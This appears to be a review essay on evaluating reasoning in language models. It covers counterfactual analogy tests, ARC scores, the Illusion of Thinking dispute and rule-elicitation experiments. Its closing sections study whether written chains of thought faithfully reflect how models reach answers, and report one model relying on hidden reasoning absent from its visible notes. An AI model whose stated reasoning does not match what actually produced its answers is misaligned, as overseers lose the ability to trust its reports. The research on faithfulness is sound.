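Suppose xylk changes to xylw. What does fztn change to? In this alphabet w comes straight after k, so the last letter has again moved one place along. The letter after n is j, so the answer is fztj. Someone who mistakenly used the ordinary alphabet would answer fzto. Someone who thought the rule was "change the last letter to w" would answer fztw, which fits the example but misses the more abstract pattern. In a harder version the last letter moves two places, so xylk becomes xylb and fztn becomes fztr.

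The relation between the strings is the same in both alphabets, so Hodel and West argued that a model with a general ability to reason by analogy should do about equally well with either. They used people's scores only to check that the new problems were sensible, not as a standard for GPT-3 to reach. This is a better use of human participants than asking whether the model resembles them, because people's success shows that a problem can be solved, whatever method a machine might use.

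GPT-3 did worse with the new alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended the experiment to several GPT models. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of their usual places, or replaced letters with symbols such as % and &. People solved these variants about as well as the original problems, while the models did substantially worse. Lewis and Mitchell found a similar difference in most cases when they altered the other kinds of problem from 2023, which included grids of digits and short stories.

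### The reply about counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, made two replies. They first pointed out that they had invented many of the original problems for the study, so that GPT-3 could not have memorised them. In one, the solver had to carry a pattern from letters over to words: pqr changes to pqs, so how should "cold, cool, warm" change? (The last word becomes "hot".)

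Webb and colleagues also replied that the made-up alphabet tests something besides analogy. The solver has to work out where each letter stands in an unfamiliar list, which they say requires counting. Language models of that period were bad at counting, so a model might understand the analogy and still get the letter wrong.

To test this, they gave the problems to GPT-4 with and without the ability to write and run code. Without code, it did significantly worse than people, but with code its accuracy was not significantly different from theirs. Nobody told GPT-4 to use code for these problems, and it did so only to find the positions of letters. Its mistakes were also often reasonable, as 46% followed a less abstract rule that still fitted the example, compared with 39% of the human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's earlier work.

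The experiment changed how much working GPT-4 wrote out, as well as its ability to count. The version without code was told to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out a long chain of thought first. Some of the improvement may have come from the written working, and we can't tell how much without a third condition in which GPT-4 writes out its working but has no code.

Lewis and Mitchell had also tried to rule out a simpler problem, that the models misinterpreted "next" when the alphabet was reordered. They gave the models an altered alphabet and a letter, and asked which letter came next. The models were generally right. This weakens the counting explanation for problems that need a single step but does not refute it, because finding one letter in isolation is easier than finding several while also working out the pattern, and problems with a two-place move need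 more counting.

Whichever explanation is right, GPT-4 went from clearly below people to about their level when it could write code to find a letter in a list. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that it could solve only analogies like those in its training data. Webb and colleagues admit that people don't write code for this. Code was still a legitimate way to get the letter, and the model also had to find the analogy.

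### Auxiliary oversight

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use this dispute to illustrate a mistake they call auxiliary oversight. An evaluator makes this mistake by overlooking that a model may have failed for some reason other than lacking the ability the task is meant to measure. The made-up alphabet is a good example because a person who can see the alphabet barely notices the work of finding a letter in it.

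An evaluator can also give people more help than the model gets. In the sentence "The keys that the man near the doors holds are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", although "man" and "doors" come between them. Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. He added a few examples to the models' prompts to give them a comparable introduction to the task. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more layers of nesting than the people had faced.

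The form of the question can also affect the result. Hu and Frank compared two ways of testing whether a model distinguishes the grammatical "every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "every child have studied". One was to ask the model which sentence was better, and the other was to check which sentence it gave a higher probability. The results differed, and models often scored higher with the second method. Like many people, a model can use grammar well but answer questions about it poorly.

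Millière and Rathkopf also discuss limits on how much computation a model can do before answering. They compare answering immediately to mental arithmetic, and writing a chain of thought to using pen and paper. A model may fail a problem when it can write only a little text and solve it when it can write more. This could well partly explain GPT-4's results when it had to give only the answer.

Almost any failure could be blamed on some auxiliary factor, and then no evidence could count against the claim that the model can reason, just as Gilestro's mimicry trap lets no evidence count against the denial. This can be avoided by removing the supposed factor and testing again. Lampinen did this, and the models' scores rose. If they had stayed the same, the factor would not have explained the failure. Millière and Rathkopf also require an auxiliary demand to be conceptually separate from the ability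 being tested, and whether a demand meets this condition is more open to disagreement. Someone could argue that handling an unfamiliar ordering is part of general reasoning by analogy. But few would say the same of counting, which was the only thing GPT-4 needed code for.

### Small changes to stories and sums

Besides letter strings, researchers altered several other tests in this period, including tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. In a standard problem, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label and can't see inside. The model is asked what Sam thinks the bag contains. The right answer is chocolate, and GPT models of 2022 and 2023 often gave it. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the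 bag transparent. Sam can now see the popcorn, so the right answer is popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered chocolate.

Giving the answer to the familiar story suggests that the model recalled it. But the model might also have tracked Sam's beliefs correctly and failed to connect "transparent" with being able to see inside, so a careful experimenter would ask about that separately. In either case, the original success was much weaker evidence than it had seemed.

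*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by several of the Apple researchers who later wrote *The Illusion of Thinking*, turned questions from a popular set of school mathematics problems into templates, so that a program could change the names and numbers. The same model's score varied from one version to the next, and scores tended to fall when the numbers changed. They fell much further when the researchers added a sentence that sounded relevant but was not. For example, when the added sentence described some of the fruit in a problem as smaller than average, models often subtracted the small fruit.

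*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, attributes some of these errors to the fact that language models are trained to predict text. If this is right, a model should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on problems with a single correct answer that doesn't depend on likelihood. The researchers tested this with simple ciphers that shift every letter a fixed number of places. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message says, but GPT-4 was more accurate when the message was an ordinary sentence than when it was an improbable string of words. The effect is a little like belief bias, but it depends on how probable the text is rather than how believable the conclusion is.

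These results are now mostly of historical interest as measures of ability. McCoy and colleagues later found that OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, was much more accurate on many of the tasks, though it still did better when the answer was probable text. By 2026 it was hard to find even trick questions on which people had a clear lead. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and misleading wording. Nine people without special knowledge averaged 83.7%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable scored 81.9%. With only nine people, such a small difference means little, and the SimpleBench team has since crossed out its statement that people outperform every model it has tested.

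The older experiments are still relevant to how models should be tested. GPT-3.5's correct answer to the original popcorn story was not good evidence that it had worked out what Sam believed, and nobody could have known that from the original score alone. A newer model that gets both versions right provides better evidence. But Ullman's variants are now public too, and a model may have been trained on them, so each new generation of models needs to be tested on new variants.

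### Puzzles that grow

Instead of altering the content of a question, Shojaee and colleagues altered its size. The rules of a puzzle stay the same as it grows, so a system that has a general method should be able to go on using it. They chose four puzzles:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
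- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks to match a target.

The prompt contained all the rules, and a simulator checked every move. The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and some experiments also used OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each size. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens (the chunks into which models divide text).

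On small puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models and used less text. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, which Shojaee and colleagues call a collapse. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. Models given the correct method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping still failed at about the same puzzle size.

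Claude's performance was also inconsistent. It could make more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It was nearly perfect with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples. They conclude that current models do not develop general methods for solving problems beyond a certain level of complexity.

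### Long lists and impossible crossings

Alex Lawsen replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment written largely by the language model Claude Opus. It argues that most of the apparent failures came from the experiment's design. The most damaging point is about River Crossing. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues tested such cases and scored every one as a failure.

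Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the River Crossing test with only solvable puzzles and a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This is less impressive than the puzzle's size suggests, because a simple pattern works for any number of pairs: two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and so on. Gemini had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty. However, Claude's failure with three pairs was on a solvable puzzle, so Lawsen's objection does not explain it.

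The Tower of Hanoi is harder to settle. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the list. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens a move, twelve disks would need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen about 82,000, which is over the limit. But most of the models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks, when their answers would still have fit well within the limit. Lawsen accepts this and says the models cut their answers short anyway. In someone else's replication, one model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

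Lawsen also notes that small errors add up quickly. If a system has the same probability p of getting each move right, and one mistake spoils the solution, its chance of solving a puzzle that takes M moves is pᴹ.

| Disks | Moves | Success with 1 slip in 100 moves | Success with 1 slip in 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0% | 2% |

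A system that knows the method perfectly could therefore still show something like a collapse. A person could too, since few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake. This would also explain why giving systems the method did not help, since knowing what to do next does not prevent slips.

But slips at a constant rate do not fit the results very well. If "nearly perfect" with five disks means at least 95%, Claude would make no more than about one slip in 600 moves and should solve eight disks about two times in three. Yet the solutions it tried in its chain of thought were almost never right with eight disks or more. A constant rate also does not explain why it failed sooner with twelve disks than with ten. Either the model became less accurate as the puzzle grew, or it stopped following the method.

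Lawsen tried to test whether models knew the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi without making them write out every move, which may be an unfairly long task. He asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy, though he ran too few trials for a precise figure. However, the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so a model could write the program from memory.

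Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the length explanation more directly. They asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached, so no single answer was long. Success rates still fell at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, the results were worse, with trouble starting at four disks. The pair usually made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. The researchers conclude that output limits don't fully explain the failures, and that the models also had limited ability to follow a long plan. That seems right for the models they and Shojaee tested, although errors can still add up over many short answers.

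A better experiment would record what kind of error comes first, which a final score of zero does not show. *LEAD* (2026) describes one for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The prompt includes the best strategy, and the model has to write down each move and the resulting position. A wrong move means the model has misapplied the strategy, while a right move followed by a wrong position means it has made a mistake in carrying the move out.

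Lawsen raises a similar problem with Blocks World. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is very hard to find in general, but the simulator accepted any solution that worked. A model that followed its instructions would therefore have attempted a harder problem than the one it was scored on.

*The Illusion of Thinking* shows that reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures exactly, which is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to use a model for such work. The paper is much weaker evidence that these models were not reasoning at all, because knowing the size of the puzzle at which a model fails tells us little about how it produced the moves before its first mistake.

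### Easy questions, many times over

By late 2026, the best models were good enough that researchers had begun to ask how consistently these models answered easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. For example, the models had to count the mugs at the front of a picture that had no steam rising from them, and name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

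The questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. The five best models, all from 2026, answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. They averaged only 85.8% on a measure of consistency within families, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The lower figure might seem to follow from requiring a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly. If it has a 97% chance on each question and its errors are independent, it should succeed on 0.97⁴, or about 88.5%, of families. The observed score would then be 2.7 percentage points too low, which might suggest some extra inconsistency.

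But Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four questions correctly on all four attempts. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being correct, a model would get all 16 right about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The models did about 24 points better than that. Extra inconsistency is therefore not needed to explain the fall from 97% to 86%, but the small size of the fall still needs explaining.

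The errors were probably concentrated in a few difficult questions. About 3% of all answers were wrong, and 14% of families had at least one wrong answer, so roughly one answer in five was wrong in those families. If the errors had been independent, they would have affected about 39% of families.

The 88.5% figure is still useful because it is what we would expect if a model's four attempts at a question were always either all correct or all incorrect, and its errors were otherwise independent. The next table compares both predictions with the results.

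| | Single attempt | Prediction if all 16 answers are independent | Prediction if repeated attempts always agree | Observed family score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five best models | About 97% | 61% | 89% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 91% | 92.4% |

Both observed scores are much closer to the second prediction. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models, scored slightly above that prediction, which suggests that when it found a question difficult, it tended to find the variants difficult too. However, repeated attempts sometimes gave different results. The five best models solved every family at least once, so inability alone does not explain their failures.

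Most of the errors also had little to do with inference. According to Kelly and colleagues, 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the main types were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In a test of reasoning, reading the picture is an auxiliary demand. More time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, as we would expect if the models were reasoning from a wrong description of the picture.

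The exam is not a representative sample of easy questions either. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd, and models fail on such questions more often than on simple tasks in general. To reduce contamination, they have kept 432 of the 544 questions private.

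People make mistakes on these questions too. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, although the exam includes only original questions that at least three of four raters answered correctly. The best models scored higher on a single attempt. Comparing the human average with those models' 85.8% on families would be unfair, because a person with an independent 9.2% chance of error on each answer would get all 16 questions in a family right only about 21% of the time.

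## Experiments that ask for the rule behind an answer

Altering a question shows indirectly what a model's answer depends on. Researchers can test this more directly by giving the model a puzzle whose answer follows from an unstated rule and asking for both the answer and the rule. The best-known puzzles of this kind are those in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019.

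An ARC puzzle starts with a few demonstrations, each a pair of grids of coloured squares, one before and one after some transformation. The solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30, with ten possible colours, and an answer counts only if every square is right.

### Many rules fit the same examples

The demonstrations never determine the answer by logic alone. If the missing grid is 3 by 3, there are 10^9 ways to colour it, and for each of them some rule fits every demonstration, however implausible that rule is. It could be "do what the demonstrations do, but turn this particular grid into that one".

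Bayes' theorem makes the same point. Let D be the demonstrations, and let R₁ and R₂ be two rules that both reproduce them exactly. Then P(D | R₁) and P(D | R₂) are both 1, so

P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = P(R₁) / P(R₂).

The demonstrations cancel out, and the choice between the rules depends entirely on how plausible each one was beforehand.

Chollet therefore had to decide which rules a solver should find plausible, and he chose the ones that people find plausible. He drew on "core knowledge", basic concepts such as objects, number and simple geometry that some developmental psychologists think people have from very early in life. He also assumed that a simple combination of these concepts is better than a complicated one. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, quote his aim of making these assumptions "as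 close as possible to innate human priors". He argued that this would allow fair comparisons between machines and people.

An ARC score covers both reasoning and human-likeness, because the correct answer is the one that follows from the rule a person would find natural. With syllogisms, researchers could score an answer's validity separately from its resemblance to people's answers.

People do seem to share these assumptions. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people, who had up to three attempts at each. Participants solved about 90% of the puzzles in one experiment and 80% in another. Even people who got a puzzle wrong often gave the same wrong grid, which suggests that people tend to misread a puzzle in the same way.

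A preference for simple rules need not be unique to humans. ARC Prize (2025), which runs contests and official tests based on ARC, describes CompressARC, a tiny neural network that trains only on the puzzle it is solving and looks for the shortest description of it. It solved 20% of one set of puzzles. But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. "The colour in the middle" is short for someone looking at a picture, while "the second-smallest number" may be just as short for a system that receives the colours as numbers.

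Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, take a similar approach with a program that contains no neural network. It searches for rules that compress the examples well, guided by detectors for core-knowledge concepts, and returns a weighted set of answers instead of one. This is sensible when several rules fit the examples, although ARC gives credit only for the intended answer.

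### Scores on ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3

Chollet's original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. A 2024 contest offered $600,000 for a program that exceeded 85% on a private set of them, and the best entry reached about 54%. Chollet and colleagues then tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on a different set of 100 puzzles. It scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort, which Chollet called a genuine breakthrough. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set.

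ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles in the same format. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. When Chollet (2026) introduced it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI systems scored below 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

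The last figure depends on software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize's standard setup preserves only the notes the model writes. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 scored 70.3% in that setup, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which led with 81.2%.

These scores show that models now find the intended answer to nearly all the grid puzzles, but not which rules they used to find it. The models may also have become familiar with the format. Developers normally give a model each grid as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. ARC Prize concluded that the training data probably contained a lot of ARC material.

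Beger and colleagues tested for this kind of familiarity by replacing the digits with symbols such as & and %. They ran GPT-5.2 twice on each set of puzzles. Its score fell from 77% to 63% and from 81% to 67% on ARC-AGI-1, and from 23% to 17% and from 23% to 13% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suggest that the model had become too closely adapted to the digits and may have been using numerical patterns among them.

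The fall supports that suggestion, though symbols may just be harder for a model to read. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would be a better test, because the model would still be reading digits. GPT-5.2 still solved about two-thirds of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols, which it could hardly have done by comparing the sizes of numbers, since there were none to compare.

### Asking for the rule

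The main experiment by Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues used ConceptARC, a simpler set of puzzles. It has 480 tasks, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Its designers meant the tasks to be easy for people.

The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025. Each had to give the output grid and a rule in plain English. The models received the tasks as digits or as images, with or without the ability to write and run Python code. The researchers compared the results with data from an earlier study in which people saw the tasks as images, drew the output and described their rule.

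The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. They called a rule correct-intended if it captured the concept the designers had in mind, correct-unintended if it fitted every demonstration in some other way, and incorrect if it did not fit the demonstrations. The rules were English sentences, so sorting them took judgement. When four members of the team independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed about 85% of the time on average.

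In one task, each demonstration contains several objects, and the transformation removes the top one and the bottom one. A person gave exactly that rule. With digits as input, the models' rules were:

- Claude removed the topmost and bottommost coloured regions, which is the intended rule.
- Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removed the first two. This fitted every demonstration, so it was correct-unintended, but it produced the wrong grid.
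- o3 removed every object of the smallest size. This did not fit all the demonstrations, so it was incorrect.

The table uses invented sizes to show how such rules can agree at first and then give different answers. Each grid has four objects, whose sizes are listed from top to bottom.

| | Sizes | Top and bottom (person, Claude) | Two smallest (Gemini) | All of the smallest size (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
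| Demonstration 1 | 2, 6, 5, 2 | Removes 1st and 4th | Removes 1st and 4th | Removes 1st and 4th |
| Demonstration 2 | 2, 6, 5, 3 | Removes 1st and 4th | Removes 1st and 4th | Removes only the 1st |
| Test | 6, 2, 4, 5 | Removes 1st and 4th | Removes 2nd and 3rd | Removes only the 2nd |

The second demonstration refutes o3's rule, but neither demonstration refutes Gemini's.

An unintended rule can also give the right grid. In another task, the solver must pick the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occurred least often and choose the second smallest. If the grid is red, grey and cyan, coded 2, 5 and 8, both rules give 5. If the order changes to 5, 2 and 8, the middle colour is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5.

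A model may not have one fixed rule for a task. When the researchers ran the models three times on 48 of the tasks, a model's rule received the same classification all three times in only about 55% of cases. Overall accuracy and the proportions of each kind of rule varied much less between runs, so they are more reliable than individual examples of a model's rule.

### Right grids and the rules behind them

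The next table gives the percentage of tasks for which each solver produced the right grid.

| | Digits | Digits, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | – | – | 73 | – |

With digits, o3 did slightly better than people. Claude scored 60.2%, partly because the answer format was strict. It would have scored 72.5% if the researchers had accepted grids with stray brackets or commas.

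Beger and colleagues classified the rules that all three models gave in the conditions where the models could use Python. When o3 received the grids as digits, about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The researchers conclude that accuracy can substantially overestimate how well a model grasps the intended abstractions. But these figures combine unintended rules with incorrect ones, which have very different implications for reasoning. The following percentages are for correct grids only.

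| | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |

Almost all of the difference between o3 and people comes from unintended rules. Incorrect rules accounted for 6.3% of o3's correct grids and 4.1% of people's, or 5.0% if we leave out the rules that nobody could classify. With only 363 correct grids from o3, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Claude had the lowest combined figure of the three models, at about 19%, but the highest proportion of incorrect rules.

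The unclassified human rules make the comparison less certain. Some participants gave no usable rule, and others wrote one too unclear to judge. If all of these rules had been unintended or incorrect, the human total would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the true figure could well be higher than 7%. The earlier study also did not collect rules from people who got the grid wrong.

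### What an unintended rule shows

If a solver produces the right grid but states an incorrect rule, this is evidence that it did not infer the rule from the examples, because the stated rule does not fit them. This evidence is not conclusive, because a solver might find the right rule and describe it badly. Some of the incorrect rules that people state may also be bad descriptions of the right rule.

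By contrast, Gemini inferred its unintended rule about sizes from the demonstrations, which support it as fully as they support the person's rule. The order of the colour numbers was also a real pattern in the model's input, although the designers meant the numbers only as labels. Beger and colleagues state that they do not regard such rules as incorrect. Their category measures a mismatch with human concepts, so the proportion of intended rules partly measures human-likeness.

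The published percentages group all the unintended rules together, but some are much poorer inductions than others. In one task, o3 in effect gave a separate case for each demonstration, which provides no basis for predicting the next grid. In another, the only plausible outputs were a cyan line along the top or down the right side. o3 missed the principle that decides between them and relied on whether the grid already contained a cyan square, a rule that fitted the demonstrations but would be right only about half the time on new grids. In a task about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the shape at the bottom of the pile as the colour that filled the smallest fraction of its surrounding rectangle. This happened to work for the demonstrations and all their test grids, but would fail if a shape lower in the pile were more solid. By contrast, o3 once isolated a repeated object by finding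 the shortest block of rows and columns that would reproduce the pattern, a long-winded procedure that might well work on many other grids.

The published figures for o3 with digits and Python let readers calculate how often each kind of rule led to the right grid.

| Kind of rule | Number of tasks | Tasks with the right grid |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | About 275 | 96% |
| Unintended | About 137 | 55% |
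| Incorrect | About 65 | 35% |

Unintended rules therefore often failed on the next grid, even though they fitted the demonstrations. Part of the reason is that people made the puzzles. If someone designed puzzles around the order of the colour numbers, Gemini's kind of rule would do well and a person looking at coloured squares would fail. Task difficulty may also matter, because a hard task could lead to both an odd rule and a wrong grid.

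The human rule is still better for many uses. Beger and colleagues argue that people will find it easier to work with a system that shares their concepts and can explain itself in those terms. They add that unhuman reasoning can be desirable in science, for example to find new patterns in protein sequences.

The models' preference for unintended rules might come from the digits. Nobody has given people the same rows of digits, and people might notice numerical patterns too if digits were all they could see. The digits could also explain why the models' rules mentioned cells, rows and values more often than people's did, and objects and shapes less often. However, the digits are probably not the whole explanation. Among rules that fitted the demonstrations, about 30% were unintended when the models received digits and 27% when they received images, though some of the unintended rules for images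 may have come from misreading the picture.

### Good rules with wrong grids

With images, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. o3 gave the intended rule for 40.0% of tasks and the right grid for 29.2%. Gemini's figures were 23.5% and 5.8%, and Claude's were 14.4% and 6.9%. So in many cases a model understood the transformation but could not carry it out on the new grid.

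Much of the models' difficulty was in reading the image, which was an auxiliary demand. They misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours, and such errors appeared in 49% of o3's classified answers and 77% of Gemini's. Asking the models for their rules showed what they had worked out, which the low scores alone would have hidden.

This conclusion assumes that the model used the rule it stated. With both digits and images, more than 90% of the grids matched the rule given with them, whether or not the grid was correct. This is good evidence that the rule and the grid are linked, but the model could have arrived at the grid first and then described it. The result also doesn't settle whether models' explanations are faithful in general.

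### Rules that a computer can run

Researchers can avoid some of this doubt by having a model write its rule as a program. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of a language model write programs for a puzzle and test them. Another stage inspects the results and revises the proposed grids. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Running a program on the demonstrations shows whether its rule fits them, without anyone having to interpret an English sentence. But it can't distinguish the intended rule from an unintended one that also fits the demonstrations.

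The games in ARC-AGI-3 help with that problem because the player can act and see what happens. If two rules fit everything seen so far, the player can try a move for which they predict different results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives examples of a model doing this. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, GPT-6 Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and the patrols' movements, and another that compared its predictions with what it observed. Unlike the human players, the model could run code in that experiment.

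GPT-6 Astra also played without writing code. It kept notes on objects, rules and plans in a terse algebraic shorthand it had invented for the games. When run with the software that preserves its hidden reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. Few people would write such notes, but a player who misunderstood the rules would probably not finish so quickly.

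However, the notes are not a complete record of the model's reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% when it could carry only the notes from one move to the next, and 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning. It was therefore using information that a reader of the notes would not have seen.

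## Experiments on written chains of thought

GPT-6 Astra's notes were brief, but a full chain of thought can run to many pages, and it often reads like a person's working. DeepSeek-R1 writes "wait", "hmm" and "aha", as though it had just noticed something. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) calls the tendency to perceive a mind in such text "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should stop calling the text "reasoning" or "thinking", because those words suggest that a reader can follow how the model reached its answer.

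How much a written chain of thought reveals about a model's reasoning depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the answer. Faithfulness is different from validity. A pupil who copies a neighbour's answer and then adds a correct derivation has given a valid but unfaithful explanation. If a bad argument had convinced her and she reported it, her explanation would be faithful but invalid.

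Experimenters need the whole chain to test its faithfulness. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users only summaries. Most of the experiments therefore use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### Removing or altering a step

The simplest experiment is to damage part of a chain and see whether the model's answer changes. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows how easily the results can mislead. Garcia gave models school mathematics problems with finished chains, replaced one third of each chain with wrong steps, and measured how much accuracy fell. These chains usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". For a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, damaging the last third lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia deleted the answer line and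 kept the rest of the working, the same damage lowered accuracy by only 4 points. The model had mostly been copying the last line, but the first result alone might have suggested that it does its important reasoning near the end.

Garcia also left the working correct and changed only the final line, making it wrong. Models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) got almost every question wrong. Phi-4, with 14 billion, followed the wrong line 30% of the time, and a Qwen model with 32 billion did so about 1% of the time. The problem may therefore be much less serious in large models. The models were reading finished chains in these tests, and when they wrote their own, they had settled on the answer early in fewer than 5% of cases.

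A step in a chain of thought may be useful even if deleting it changes nothing. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that interventions on single steps revealed little, because chains are redundant and a model can recover the answer from the remaining steps. Similarly, someone who loses one line of a long division can usually reconstruct it from the others.

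Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid damaging the chain. They stop it at some point, let the model continue from there 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. Then they do the same one step later. If s is the text so far and a is the next step, the importance of the step is its "advantage",

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the probability of reaching that answer from s, and Q(s, a) is the probability after adding the step.

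In one chain of thought about a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look equally important, but only the second changed the probability of reaching the final answer, which was correct. It led the model to find a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%. Language models asked to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable accuracy. Training a model to do this helped a lot with chains that ended in a wrong answer and much less with those that ended in a right one.

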